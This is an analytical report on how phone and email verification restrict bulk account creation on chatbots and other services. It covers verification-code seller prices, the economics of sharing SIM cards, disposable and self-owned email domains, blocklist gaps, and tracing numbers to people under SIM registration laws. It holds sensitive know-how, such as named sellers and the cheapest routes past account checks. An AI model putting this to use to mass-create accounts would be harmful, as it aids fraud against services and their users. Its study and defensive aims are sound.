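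Governments are also trying to limit what people can do with a SIM card after they buy it. From January 2027, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, will require carriers to cap the volume of messages on pay-as-you-go cards, according to PYMNTS's *Ofcom Announces New Rules to Combat Mobile Messaging Scams* (2026). The rules target scam texts, and the cap might not affect a farm that only receives codes, since it would send few messages or none. Latvia will instead require prepaid SIM users to register from September 2027, according to UA.News' *Latvia to require prepaid SIM card registration from 2027*.

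### Making the user send the text

A service can also reverse the phone check by showing a code on the screen and asking the user to text it to a number the service controls. When the message arrives, the service matches the code to the sign-up and confirms the number that sent it. The user must therefore be able to send texts from the number, not just read the ones it receives.

Requiring the user to text a code from the number would defeat a public gateway that only displays incoming messages. Sellers whose systems only receive codes and pass them on would need a way to send each customer's code from the right SIM card. Each attempt would use an outgoing text, which may cost money and gives the carrier another chance to notice unusual activity. Caps like Ofcom's could then affect verification sellers as well as scammers.

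Moreno and colleagues note that fraudsters sometimes request large numbers of codes for phone numbers belonging to one carrier, which shares the resulting revenue with them. The company sending the codes pays for this traffic. Having users send the texts instead protects the service from this fraud, because it no longer sends codes.

SIM farms would be harder to stop this way, because many of them exist to send texts in bulk. The service would also need protection against forged sender numbers, and honest users without credit for an outgoing text could be shut out. The change would not help to identify the person at the keyboard either, because Maria could text the code for Leo as easily as she read it to him.

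## How much does a phone check cost someone who wants many accounts?

Someone who wants thousands of accounts can pay sellers to receive the verification codes instead of running a SIM farm. In 2024–25, one code on a US number cost 26 cents on average. An account can cost more than that, because some attempts fail, or less, because the owner of a SIM card can use it for several accounts.

### Prices in the Cambridge index

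The best recent price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the daily price of a verification for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) presented the index.

The researchers calculate prices from four of the ten sellers with the most web traffic, and keep others in reserve. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) names the four as SMSActivate, 5Sim, SMShub and SMSPVA. A program collects each seller's price and stock for every combination of country and platform. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the averages give more weight to offers with more stock. However, stock doesn't show how many numbers are sold, and it can include numbers that a platform will reject.

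Between 25 July 2024 and 27 July 2025, a phone verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules.

Prices also vary by platform. Worldwide averages ranged from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp, with Telegram at $0.89. The gap was wider for US numbers, which cost about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X when Reuters consulted the index. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, suggested that verification for messaging apps may cost more because the apps vet new accounts more strictly.

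Messaging apps also show other users a number's country, so a buyer who wants to look local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another. Chatbots are like Facebook in this respect. Nobody outside Anthropic sees the number behind a Claude account, so a buyer can choose the cheapest country that the company accepts.

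These prices are per attempt, and an attempt may fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large seller and over 90 per cent with another. Dek says some platforms ban the network address behind a failed registration, so the buyer may have to pay for a new connection as well as a new code.

COTSI covers OpenAI, but its methodology gives no price for it, and neither the university's announcement nor Reuters' report gives one for ChatGPT, Claude or any of their competitors. The US prices for X and WhatsApp suggest that a code for a chatbot account costs roughly 8 cents to $3. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse VoIP numbers, so a code that works for them probably requires a physical SIM or an eSIM and costs more than the cheapest codes.

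Prices may also have changed since July 2025. News Anarchist's *SMS-Activate is gone, anyone moved to HeroSMS* (2026) is weak evidence, but it reports that one of the four sellers has closed and that another service claims to use "the same infrastructure".

### What phone-verified Google accounts cost in 2014

*Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) shows how far a platform can move the price of accounts by changing which phone numbers it accepts. The researchers studied the trade in phone-verified Google accounts for ten months, buying 4,695 of them and examining a random sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse.

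The team's first 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts came from seven sellers, who charged $85 to $500 per thousand, according to its slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*. All the accounts worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68 per cent within a month. Although the phone check did not stop the trade, it raised the price to 10 to 100 times that of accounts without one. A thousand Mail.ru email accounts, by comparison, cost $5, and a thousand Yahoo accounts cost $8.

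Sellers then found a way to get phone numbers for almost nothing. A free texting service gave a new VoIP number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. With that number, a seller could claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, each of which could verify five Google accounts, so one CAPTCHA was enough to verify 25 accounts. Paid CAPTCHA solvers charged $0.70 per thousand, so the numbers for 10,000 accounts cost 28 cents.

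Thomas and colleagues attribute 60 to 80 per cent of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January to VoIP numbers, compared with 24 per cent over the whole sample. Meanwhile, the market price of a phone-verified Google account fell by 30 to 40 per cent. They thought short-lived Indian and Indonesian numbers, probably from people paid to receive codes, had contributed to the fall.

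In January, Google blocked the VoIP numbers that people were getting by solving CAPTCHAs. It allowed only one account on any other known VoIP number, and applied the same limit to some Indian and Indonesian carriers. Prices returned to their earlier level. The timing and a later purchase of accounts are consistent with Google's action having caused the recovery, but do not prove it. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, the share verified through Bandwidth.com, the carrier behind many of the VoIP numbers, had dropped from 80 per cent to 12 per cent. Some sellers had already moved to VoIP services the team had not seen before.

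Google had a good reason to limit some carriers' numbers instead of blocking them. Among the most abused carriers, only Bandwidth.com had mostly abusive registrations, and even there 41 per cent were legitimate. At the others, 91 to 99 per cent were legitimate, so a block would have shut out far more honest users than abusers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than Google did by refusing all VoIP numbers. Google's experience suggests that such a ban can remove the cheapest way to pass the check, and that the price of an account then depends mainly on what sellers pay for SIM cards and how many accounts they can register with each one.

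### Sharing one SIM card between several accounts

In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many by running many accounts. Services try to make this expensive by requiring something costly for each account, such as a phone number. But if one number can verify several accounts, its owner pays for it only once. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates this saving, which the paper calls identity amortization.

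In their basic model, each number costs K and can support up to m accounts. Each account also has a cost c that nobody can share, such as solving a CAPTCHA. The cost of g accounts is then:

- with a separate number for each account: g × (K + c)
- with shared numbers: K × (g ÷ m, rounded up) + g × c

Maleki and colleagues test this with 2013–14 prices that Thomas and colleagues published. A buyer could pay $0.14 for a single code, which verified one account, or buy SIM cards in bulk for $0.14 to $0.42 each. Maleki and colleagues assume that a SIM can support five accounts, because 58 per cent of the abusive accounts in the Google study were on a number shared by five or more accounts. The table shows the cost per account of the SIM card alone.

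| Accounts per SIM | SIM at $0.14 (2014 price) | SIM at $0.42 (2014 price) |
|---|---|---|
| One | $0.14 | $0.42 |
| Three | $0.047 | $0.14 |
| Five | $0.028 | $0.084 |

Someone who bought a separate code for each of 60 accounts would pay $8.74, including just over half a cent per account for a CAPTCHA and an email address. If they instead used 12 SIM cards for five accounts each, the total would fall to $2.02 at the lower SIM price or $5.38 at the higher one. An estimate that assumed one code per account would therefore be 4.3 times the actual cost at the lower SIM price, or 1.6 times at the higher one.

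Anthropic's limit of three accounts per number would remove the saving from sharing a SIM card only if the card cost at least $0.42. At that price, each of the three accounts would cost $0.14, the same as buying a separate code. If a SIM card costs $0.14, sharing it among three accounts brings the cost below five cents each. With the other costs included, an estimate based on separate codes would still be about 2.8 times too high, and only a limit of one account per number would remove the saving.

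Whoever controls a SIM card saves money by registering several accounts on its number. Someone who buys codes one at a time pays the seller's price for each, however many other accounts the seller has registered on the same number. Competition may force sellers to pass on part of the saving, but a SIM farm operator who opens accounts for their own use keeps all of it.

Maleki and colleagues also compare three ways of making abuse more expensive. If the price of a code rose by one cent, the person with 60 accounts would pay nothing extra, because they use SIM cards, while an honest user who had to buy a code would pay one cent more. A one-cent charge on every account would cost the abuser 60 cents and the honest user one cent. At the higher SIM price, a limit of three accounts per number would cost the abuser another $3.36 and would cost someone with a single account nothing. The limit would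 still affect people with good reasons to keep several accounts, such as the developer in the OpenAI forum who had used up a personal number at previous jobs.

Most chatbot users already have a mobile phone and can pass the check for free, so the assumption that honest users buy codes is unrealistic for them. Users without a phone may have to buy a SIM card and a device to use it in.

The model leaves out two things that could make accounts even cheaper. It covers only one service, whereas a seller who has already recovered the price of a SIM card from Facebook and Telegram customers can sell a chatbot code on the same number for whatever buyers will pay. It also excludes free VoIP numbers, although these were central to the Google study. This omission weakens one piece of the team's evidence, which is that the cheapest Google accounts sold for $0.085, less than the $0.1457 it would have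 cost to create one with its own code. Shared SIM cards could explain that price, but so could free VoIP numbers, and the team accepts that the cause is uncertain.

Maleki and colleagues repeated the calculation with the Cambridge index's US and UK prices and found that an estimate based on separate verifications would be 1.2 to 4.3 times too high. But they had to keep the old SIM prices, so the result combines figures from about ten years apart.

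Prices for ready-made accounts offer more recent evidence of the gap. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Latvia, found fake Instagram accounts selling for an average of 0.8 euro cents and X accounts for 1.3. In the Cambridge index, the average verification for either platform costs 10 US cents. Sellers would lose money if they bought a separate code for every account at that price. They may be sharing numbers, but they may also be using numbers from the cheapest countries, registering with email addresses or selling stolen accounts.

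### The price of 10,000 accounts

The best defence of phone checks is that they work if beating them costs an abuser more than an account is worth. This is a reasonable standard, especially since most honest users pay nothing.

The table shows what phone checks for 10,000 accounts would cost at the Cambridge index's average prices. Each figure is the number of accounts multiplied by the price and divided by the success rate, assuming the buyer also pays for failed attempts. The two success rates come from the test with US Facebook accounts, so they are only illustrative for chatbots and for other countries.

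| Country of number | Every attempt works | 90% work | 21% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $1,000 | $1,100 | $4,800 |
| United States | $2,600 | $2,900 | $12,400 |
| Japan | $49,300 | $54,800 | $234,800 |

A sensible buyer would spend less than the right-hand column shows, because they would notice the failures and change sellers. The reliable seller could charge about four times as much per attempt and still be the better choice. Sellers may also give refunds for codes that never arrive, in which case failures would mainly use up time and network addresses.

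The cost of passing a company's phone check depends on the cheapest country whose numbers it accepts. If a chatbot company accepts both Japanese and British numbers, a buyer can use British ones to get 10,000 accounts for about $1,000, however much Japanese numbers cost.

These are averages across many platforms, and the price for a chatbot could be well above or below them. Ten thousand accounts would cost $800 at the US price for X and about $30,000 at the US price for WhatsApp.

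### Which abuses would these prices deter?

Whether an account is worth the cost of the phone check depends on how much it earns and how long it lasts. With US phone numbers and a 90 per cent success rate, each account costs about 29 cents. To cover that, an account has to earn about a cent a day if the service closes it after 30 days, or the full 29 cents if the service closes it after one day. At the price of Japanese numbers, it has to earn 18 cents a day over 30 days, or $5.48 in one day.

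A company can therefore make a cheap phone check much more effective by closing abusive accounts quickly, though some companies do this far better than others. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought likes, comments and other engagement from fake accounts on seven social media platforms. Five weeks later, X had removed 82 per cent of those accounts and TikTok only 4 per cent. The average across the platforms was about 50 per cent, up from 13 per cent in 2024.

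Verification prices would deter schemes that need a great many accounts and earn very little from each. These might include collecting small sign-up credits or using a new account for each of thousands of worthless advertisements. If an account earns five cents before the service closes it, even a British number at ten cents makes the scheme lose money.

Phone checks would do less to stop people from getting around usage limits. A month of ChatGPT Plus cost $20 in June 2026, according to CostBench's *OpenAI pricing verification* (2026). That would buy about 77 verifications at the average US price. A free account is worth much less than a paid one, but someone who switched between dozens of them might avoid paying for a subscription, or sell access to other people. The nuisance of managing so many accounts may deter more people than the cost of verifying them. Leo, who wants only one more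 account, can use his mother's number for free.

Fraud can easily cover the cost. In the SIMCARTEL case, the known victims lost an average of about €1,500 each, enough to pay for more than 5,000 US verifications. Criminals used accounts from that network for investment scams, extortion and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide*.

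Yet the victims' total losses of nearly €5 million come to only about ten cents for each of the network's 49 million accounts. Police probably found a small fraction of the victims, and customers must have opened many accounts for other purposes, so this figure is not an estimate of what criminals earned per account. But it suggests that some large schemes may depend on very cheap accounts, and that a higher price could hurt them even if it made little difference to a fraudster with a few well-chosen victims.

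Well-funded organisations would hardly notice the expense. The 24,000 or so fraudulent accounts that Anthropic has reported would have cost about $6,200 to verify at the average US price, or $118,000 at the Japanese price. A person who wants a chatbot's help with a single crime, or wants to return after a ban, may need only one account, and no price in the index would deter them. Roozenbeek told Reuters that the costs were "absolutely trivial", which is true for these users.

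### Russia's ban on registering accounts for others

Governments can try to raise the price by punishing the people who supply the numbers. Russia did this in September 2025. Its law covers anyone who hands over a SIM card or passes on a one-time code, according to Meduza's *With scams flourishing in wartime Russia, lawmakers crack down*. Ordinary citizens face fines of 30,000 to 50,000 roubles ($380 to $630). Organisers who act for gain or to help with another crime can go to prison for up to three years, and participants who do so for up to two.

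The ban's clearest effect was that sellers withdrew Russian numbers, which would cost most buyers very little. Someone who had been paying the average Russian price of $0.08 per number could switch to British numbers at $0.10, which adds $200 to the cost of 10,000 accounts.

The ban should matter more to people who need a Russian number, for example to look local on Telegram. It may also have raised the price of accounts on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked prices in autumn 2025, a ready-made VKontakte account cost 71.5 euro cents, and the price had risen more since 2024 than for any other platform they tracked. However, VKontakte had removed 96 per cent of the fake accounts in their experiment, which could explain the increase without the ban. The lowest price for a VKontakte verification had fallen.

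Russia changed several other rules in the same year, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of this one. In April it limited each person to 20 mobile numbers. Business Magazine's *From September 1, Russians will be able to establish a self-ban* (2025) reports that almost 25,000 people had been over that limit, with six million numbers between them. That is an average of about 240 each. From September, people could also block anyone from taking out a SIM contract remotely in their name. www1.ru (2026) reported that an adviser to the upper house of parliament credited this measure with making illicit SIM cards much harder to get, but he gave no prices.

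In the first criminal case under the new law, police said the suspect had received 9,000 roubles ($111) for each SIM card contract, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia opens first criminal case under new SIM card transfer law* (2025). At eight cents per verification, a buyer would have to sell almost 1,400 codes to recover the cost of one card. Whoever paid that much probably wanted the cards for something more profitable, such as fraudulent calls, although police did not say how the cards were used.

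## How do disposable addresses get past an email check?

Phone numbers for receiving a code are cheap, but a new email address costs almost nothing, so an email check does less to limit how many accounts one person can open. This matters particularly for ChatGPT, where a new user may have to confirm only an email address.

Anyone who owns an internet domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, can create as many email addresses on it as they like. Carriers assign phone numbers from a limited supply, and a service can limit each number to three accounts. It can't apply that limit to each domain, because everyone with a Gmail address shares gmail.com.

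A domain's owner can do this quickly. In June 2025, someone opened more than 250 accounts on PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language, using addresses on one webmail domain, inbox.ru, according to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025). They opened 207 of the accounts in four hours and later published 1,525 projects with no code inside.

PyPI suspected a malicious outsider and barred the domain. It lifted the ban after learning that inbox.ru's owner had run the campaign itself, as PyPI's *inbox.ru Domain Prohibition Follow-up* (2025) explains. The company apologised and said its security team had been trying to prevent attacks on its own systems through outside software.

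### Where extra addresses come from

People who want more addresses have five main sources, and each looks different to the chatbot company.

| Source | How it works | What the chatbot company sees |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable mailbox | A website receives mail for brief use, usually without registration | A domain that may be on a public list |
| Email alias | An extra address delivers to an existing mailbox | A variation on the main address, or an address on another domain |
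| Private relay address | A company such as Apple creates an address and forwards the mail | The relay's domain, but not the main address |
| Self-owned domain | The owner can receive mail at any address on the domain | An unfamiliar domain whose age and mail server it can look up |
| Webmail account bought in bulk | A seller opens accounts with a large mail provider and sells them | An ordinary webmail address |

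Aliases that only vary the main address are the easiest to catch. Gmail ignores capital letters, full stops and anything between a plus sign and the @, so one mailbox has a huge number of addresses. *How to end password reuse on the web* (2018) points out that a service can still work out a single identifier for each user. Contributors to npm's *email_data*, a free dataset for checking addresses, are asked to do this by removing the full stops and the plus sign. If Leo tried to open a second account with a variation of his own Gmail address, a service that did this would notice.

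A self-owned domain costs less per account the more accounts its owner opens, as does a SIM card that can verify several accounts. For example, if a domain cost $10, each of 10,000 addresses on it would cost a tenth of a cent.

A domain can also pass to a stranger if its owner stops paying for it. The new owner can receive mail sent to the old addresses, including password reset links. Between early June 2025 and the publication of its *Announcement* about this risk, PyPI withdrew "verified" status from more than 1,800 addresses because their domains had begun to expire. As with recycled phone numbers, an investigator needs to know who controlled the domain on the day the user confirmed the address.

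Webmail accounts bought in bulk are the hardest to block because they use the same domains as millions of legitimate users. Okta, a company that sells login software, reports that one Vietnamese group created and sold 750 million fraudulent Outlook and Hotmail accounts. Microsoft took legal action in December 2023, but the group re-formed, and Microsoft sued again in July 2024.

Some attackers use hacked mailboxes instead. In that case the address belongs to a real person, who may know nothing about the chatbot account.

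### How people use disposable mailboxes

The first measurement study of disposable email was Hu, Peng and Wang's *Characterizing pixel tracking through the lens of disposable email services* (2019). The researchers monitored 70,000 inboxes at seven popular services and collected 2.3 million emails from 210,000 sender domains, according to Hu's slides. One of the services claimed to receive more than 100,000 emails an hour. These figures show heavy use, but they predate ChatGPT and measure messages rather than the number of accounts people opened.

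Many disposable email services let the user make up a name and open the inbox without a password. Castle's *How to detect disposable email domains* explains that anyone who knows the address can read the mail. A stranger could therefore take over an account registered with that address, as with a public SMS gateway.

That risk hardly mattered to the Russian-speaking user in OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), who developed Windows malware with ChatGPT and hid it in a fake tool for video games. The user signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then moved to a new one.

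OpenAI still found the accounts through its system for detecting cyber abuse, and banned them. It doesn't explain how it linked them or whether any had a confirmed phone number. The case shows that someone could use temporary addresses to get into ChatGPT repeatedly, and that a company can recognise a group of accounts without a useful email address for any of them.

Other users are less careful with their addresses. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case from October 2025 in which at least one address used to register a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages.

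### Why blocklists miss new domains

The usual defence against disposable mailboxes is a blocklist. When a user enters an address, the service checks its domain against a list of known disposable email domains and refuses the address if the domain is listed.

Volunteers maintain many of these lists. Anyone can propose a domain for the *disposable-email-domains* list on GitHub, but they must show where people can generate an address on it so that the maintainers can check. The project also keeps a list of legitimate domains that people often mistake for disposable ones. PyPI uses the project's blocklist alongside its own.

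Lists of disposable domains vary widely in size and upkeep. UserCheck, which sells protection against fake sign-ups, describes one with about 100,000 domains. It considers a different list the most accurate, but found that even that one missed some disposable services. The list in Packagist's *ivolo/disposable-email-domains* is no longer updated, so a service that still relies on it will miss more domains each month.

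Even a well-kept list is always late, since someone has to notice a domain and report it before the maintainers can add it. Castle, another company that sells protection against fake accounts, has published several cases where this delay made public lists useless:

- In one investigation, Castle found accounts on hundreds of domains that all used the same disposable email service. Some were .com domains with plausible company names. None appeared on public blocklists, and most paid detection services missed them too.
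- In another, Castle identified 330 domains that an attacker had registered for a single campaign. None of these were on public lists either.
- Castle's *Inside a bot operator's email verification infrastructure* describes more than 80,000 attempted registrations in less than a week, which is about eight a minute. The attackers ran their own email system instead of using a public disposable service.

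Castle has a commercial reason to publicise the failures of free lists, and it chose these cases. They show that a list can miss an entire campaign, but not what share of disposable addresses lists catch overall. PyPI, which doesn't sell a competing product, described its blocks on disposable domains in 2024 as very effective, with the major exception of the bulk-made Outlook and Hotmail accounts.

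Services can also look for signs that don't depend on a list. In the first of Castle's cases, the domains' MX records, public entries that name the server receiving a domain's mail, all pointed to the same server. A service that checks these records can recognise a new domain if it uses the same mail server as earlier ones. An attacker can avoid this by setting up a new server, but that takes more work than buying another domain.

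A domain's age is another clue. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malicious domains, says people rarely use a new domain for legitimate purposes in its first 24 hours, while criminals register and discard hundreds every day. Interisle Consulting Group's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) describes cybercrime as relying on a steady supply of cheap, disposable domains.

Refusing only domains less than a day old would still leave a large gap. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) examined about 1.52 million malicious domains that appeared between January and May 2026. They classed 89.3 per cent as attacker-created, and most of those were short-lived and used within weeks of registration. In some cases, people registered thousands through a single company in one day. The study covers malicious domains of every kind, so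 it doesn't show how many were used for fake sign-ups.

### What blocking costs honest users

A service can close some of these gaps by refusing more domains, but it will also turn away people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2024, PyPI barred new registrations from Outlook and Hotmail addresses after a campaign used them to create more than 160 projects. PyPI explained the ban in *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) and said it hoped the ban would not have to be permanent. While it lasted, an honest programmer with an Outlook address would need another address to register.

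Private relay addresses raise the same difficulty. *Web Tracking* (2015) points out that an email address in a public profile makes it easy to link someone's accounts on different websites, and that spammers collect such addresses. A relay or alias lets people give each service a different address while reading all their mail in one place. Blocking a relay's domain would shut out people taking this sensible precaution, and people who want accounts in bulk could still use webmail or their own domains.

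For this reason, Castle's *Inside the infrastructure behind fake signups* excludes services that exist mainly for privacy from its blocklist of 1,000 domains. The npm dataset lists relays such as Apple's Hide My Email separately from disposable domains. With separate lists, a chatbot company could accept relay addresses but ask for a second check if other signs, such as the device or the speed of registrations, suggest abuse.

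A relay address is also better evidence than a disposable one, because the relay service has to keep the address it forwards mail to, and an investigator may be able to obtain that address.

### Signing in through another company

Many services let users sign in with a Google, Apple or Microsoft account instead of confirming an email address directly. If a user chooses Google, for example, the chatbot's website sends them to Google to log in. Google then returns a digitally signed message confirming that the user controls a particular Google account. The message contains an identifier for that account, usually an email address, and sometimes a name.

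The chatbot company never sees the password and doesn't normally receive the phone number on the account. The name is usually what the user typed when they opened the account. If the user signs in through Apple and hides their address, the chatbot company gets a relay address.

It also can't see how carefully the other company checked the user. For *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023), Makowski and Pöhn opened test accounts with invented names and AI-generated profile pictures, mostly for experiments in late 2022. Google asked for a phone number for each new account and allowed two accounts per number, but it didn't ask for one when they opened an account through an Android phone's settings. They weren't sure whether Google recorded the number of a SIM card in the phone.

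In a small experiment with five Google accounts, the way an account was opened also affected later logins. When the experimenters logged in over public Wi-Fi in an unfamiliar place, Google asked for further proof only on accounts that had needed a phone number at sign-up. Adding a number later made no difference. Google may have changed its rules since, but two Google accounts could have passed very different checks and still look the same to a chatbot company.

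A new Claude user who signs in through Google must still pass Anthropic's phone check. A ChatGPT user who signs in through Google may face no other check, and OpenAI then knows about as much about the user as Google shares.

### The tests in *X-rated Compliance Theater*

Adult websites also use email, phone and card checks, but they use them to establish that a visitor is an adult. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) tested whether temporary credentials could pass these checks. They surveyed 154 adult sites in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy and found 15 outside companies providing age checks.

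The researchers first tried temporary email addresses from four disposable services and a phone number from a public SMS gateway. If a temporary credential failed, they tried a personal one. For payment cards, they tested only a realistic but fake number.

| Check | Operators offering it | Result with temporary or invented credentials | Result with personal credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 3 of 15 | All three refused | All three refused |
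| SMS | 1 of 15 | Accepted | Not needed |
| Credit card | 5 of 15 | All five refused | Not tested |

An email age check may use a mailbox's age as a clue to its owner's age, so being able to read the mail isn't enough to pass. Lavermicocca and colleagues say that the operators detected the temporary addresses, but these checks also rejected the researchers' own addresses, so the result is little evidence of how well the checks separate good addresses from bad ones.

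The card result is weaker still. The sites confirmed that a card was real by making a transaction, so an invented number was bound to fail. The researchers rate card checks as highly robust on this basis, but they didn't try a borrowed, stolen or prepaid card. Leo could probably get past such a check with his mother's card and her help.

The SMS result is more relevant to chatbots. The one operator accepted a number whose messages anyone could read, and within minutes it issued another proof of age for the same number. A chatbot company that failed to recognise such a number could still stop this reuse with its limit on accounts per number. One operator is too small a sample to show how often phone checks accept such numbers.

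In a finding closer to ordinary chatbot sign-up, the team also reports that 28 of the 100 most visited adult sites had an age check and let people create accounts, and that 27 of those 28 accepted a temporary email address. But the researchers also criticise sites for failing to validate addresses, so some of the 27 may never have sent a confirmation message. A chatbot company with an up-to-date blocklist could turn away more disposable addresses than these sites did.

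## Can a phone number or email address be traced to a person?

Investigators who have the phone number or email address behind a chatbot account still have to find out whose it is. A contract phone number usually leads to a named customer, because the carrier needs to know whom to bill. A rented number tends to lead to whoever owns the SIM card, and an email address may lead only to a name its user made up. Even an accurate record can name someone who never used the chatbot.

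### Two accounts in the same investigation

Suppose US police are investigating a fraud involving two Claude accounts. Maria verified one with her contract phone. Owen verified the other with a number he rented from a seller, who passed him the verification code. Both accounts show a confirmed mobile number, so Anthropic may have no reason to think they differ.

| Who may hold a record | Maria's contract number | Owen's rented number |
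|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Her number, email address, network addresses and any payment details | The same kinds of data, but with the seller's number |
| The carrier | Her name, address and payment details | The buyer of the SIM card, another phone company or no name at all |
| The seller | No seller involved | Possibly Owen's login, network address and payment |

Police start with Anthropic, which can tell them the phone number on each account. They may get no further if the company no longer has the data. OpenAI (2025) warns in its policy on government requests that it might not keep records unless an agency has asked it to preserve them. If an account never required a phone check, the company has no number to disclose.

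Police then have to work out which carrier served the number on the day of the check. If the number has since moved to another carrier, they may need to ask both.

Carriers routinely answer such questions. Verizon, one of the largest US carriers, received 65,406 subpoenas in the first half of 2021, covering 135,467 phone numbers and other identifiers. About half were only for subscriber information, typically the name and address of the customer assigned a phone number or network address. Maria's carrier would give her own name and address, and the bank card she pays her bill with would help confirm them.

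Asked the same question about Owen's number, the carrier might name whoever bought cards for a SIM farm. If the number came from a VoIP service, the carrier may name only the company that rented it. That company may have rented it to another, and each extra company requires another request.

Only the seller would have a record linking Owen to the number. It might show which customer received the code, what network address he used and how he paid. But sellers have little reason to keep such records, and many operate from other countries. Tracing usually stops at the seller unless police seize its servers, as they did in the SIMCARTEL raid, and find customer data on them.

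To trace an email address, police go to the mail provider instead of a phone carrier. The provider may have the name the user typed, a recovery phone number, and the IP addresses they logged in from. Police can take a recovery number to its carrier, so even a ChatGPT account with no phone number may lead them to one.

Other kinds of address lead elsewhere:

- A disposable mailbox that needs no registration has no customer record, although the website may keep visitor logs.
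- A relay company can disclose the main address, which police then take to that address's provider.
- For an address on a self-owned domain, police can ask the company that sold the domain who paid for it.

### Where buyers must show ID for a SIM card

A carrier can name a prepaid customer only if someone asked for a name when selling or activating the card. Many governments require this through SIM registration. According to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*, 157 governments required some proof of identity to buy a SIM card in early 2021, though the documents they accepted varied. *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, from the mobile operators' association GSMA, describes the rules as most common in Africa and notes that some countries also require biometric data.

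Elsewhere, people can activate a prepaid card just by buying credit. Worldwide, 72 per cent of mobile subscriptions were prepaid at the end of 2020.

The United States is the most important exception for chatbot companies based there, but it may not remain one. In April 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) proposed requiring phone companies to verify a customer's name, address, government ID and an alternative phone number before enabling service, mainly to stop illegal calls. Its rules already require phone companies to take "affirmative, effective" measures to know their customers, but don't specify the checks in such detail.

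The FCC has not settled how its proposed know-your-customer rules would apply to prepaid phones. It asked what checks are feasible when a third-party retailer sells the service, and whether prepaid customers can make large numbers of illegal calls at all, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026). If retailers did not have to check ID, someone could still verify a chatbot account with a SIM card bought anonymously.

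Critics told Fortune (2026) that the proposal would end anonymous prepaid phones and create a record that could endanger survivors of domestic violence, journalists and whistleblowers. Sood (2026) reported in *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones* that groups that support survivors also objected. The FCC took comments and replies until 27 July.

The FCC has also adopted rules that require internet-phone (VoIP) providers to make new national-security certifications before they get direct access to US phone numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The certifications give the FCC more information about the providers, but not about the people who rent numbers from them.

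### Does SIM registration produce accurate names?

Mexico's experience is the best-known evidence against SIM registration. Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an official assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted (GSMA, 2013). In 2012, the European Commission asked EU countries for evidence that registration had benefits. The Commission concluded, according to Privacy International, that a single EU approach would help neither criminal investigations nor the common market.

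The GSMA calls the link between registration and lower crime "unproven", but it represents the companies that have to do the registering, so it has an interest in saying this. Its Mexican example is also old now. Even if a register doesn't reduce crime overall, it could still give police the right name in particular cases. The Mexican assessment is stronger evidence than the general crime figures because it also covered investigations.

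There is little evidence on how many registrations are false or in someone else's name, but sellers of verification codes clearly obtain registered SIM cards. The Cambridge index lists prices for 197 countries, and if 157 governments require ID, most of the listed countries must require it. Photo ID rules appear to make Japanese numbers expensive, but buyers can still get them.

In Russia, some people had about 240 phone numbers each. The carrier could name the registered customer for every number, but that customer can hardly have been using 240 phones. Registrations can also mislead when someone sells a SIM contract, as police say a suspect did in the first case under Russia's new law. The carrier may then have a real name and genuine ID on record, but they belong to someone other than the person using the number.

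SIM registration can also cut off honest customers. The GSMA points out that some lose their service when they miss a deadline, sometimes without warning and for reasons beyond their control. They could not then receive a verification code for a chatbot account.

### China's real-name rule

China has the strongest link between phone numbers and legal identities. Since September 2013, carriers have had to check an identity document before connecting a customer. They must record the type of document and the name, number and address on it, according to DigiChina's translation of the *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations* (2013). If a customer sends someone else to arrange the service, the carrier must record both people's identities. Carriers must refuse anyone who shows no document, a forged one, or someone else's without authority.

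Carriers must keep these details for as long as the customer has the number and for two years afterwards. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Registration of Authentic Identity Information of Telephone Subscribers* (2013) lists the rule as still valid.

The register was incomplete at first. In 2016 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered carriers to register every remaining customer by the end of the year and cut off customers who didn't comply (*工业和信息化部关于进一步防范和打击通讯信息诈骗工作的实施意见*, 2016). Shops had to read the buyer's identity card with a machine, check it online and photograph them on the spot. For online sales, carriers had to use live video or a similar method. They also had to recheck everyone with five or more SIM cards from the same carrier.

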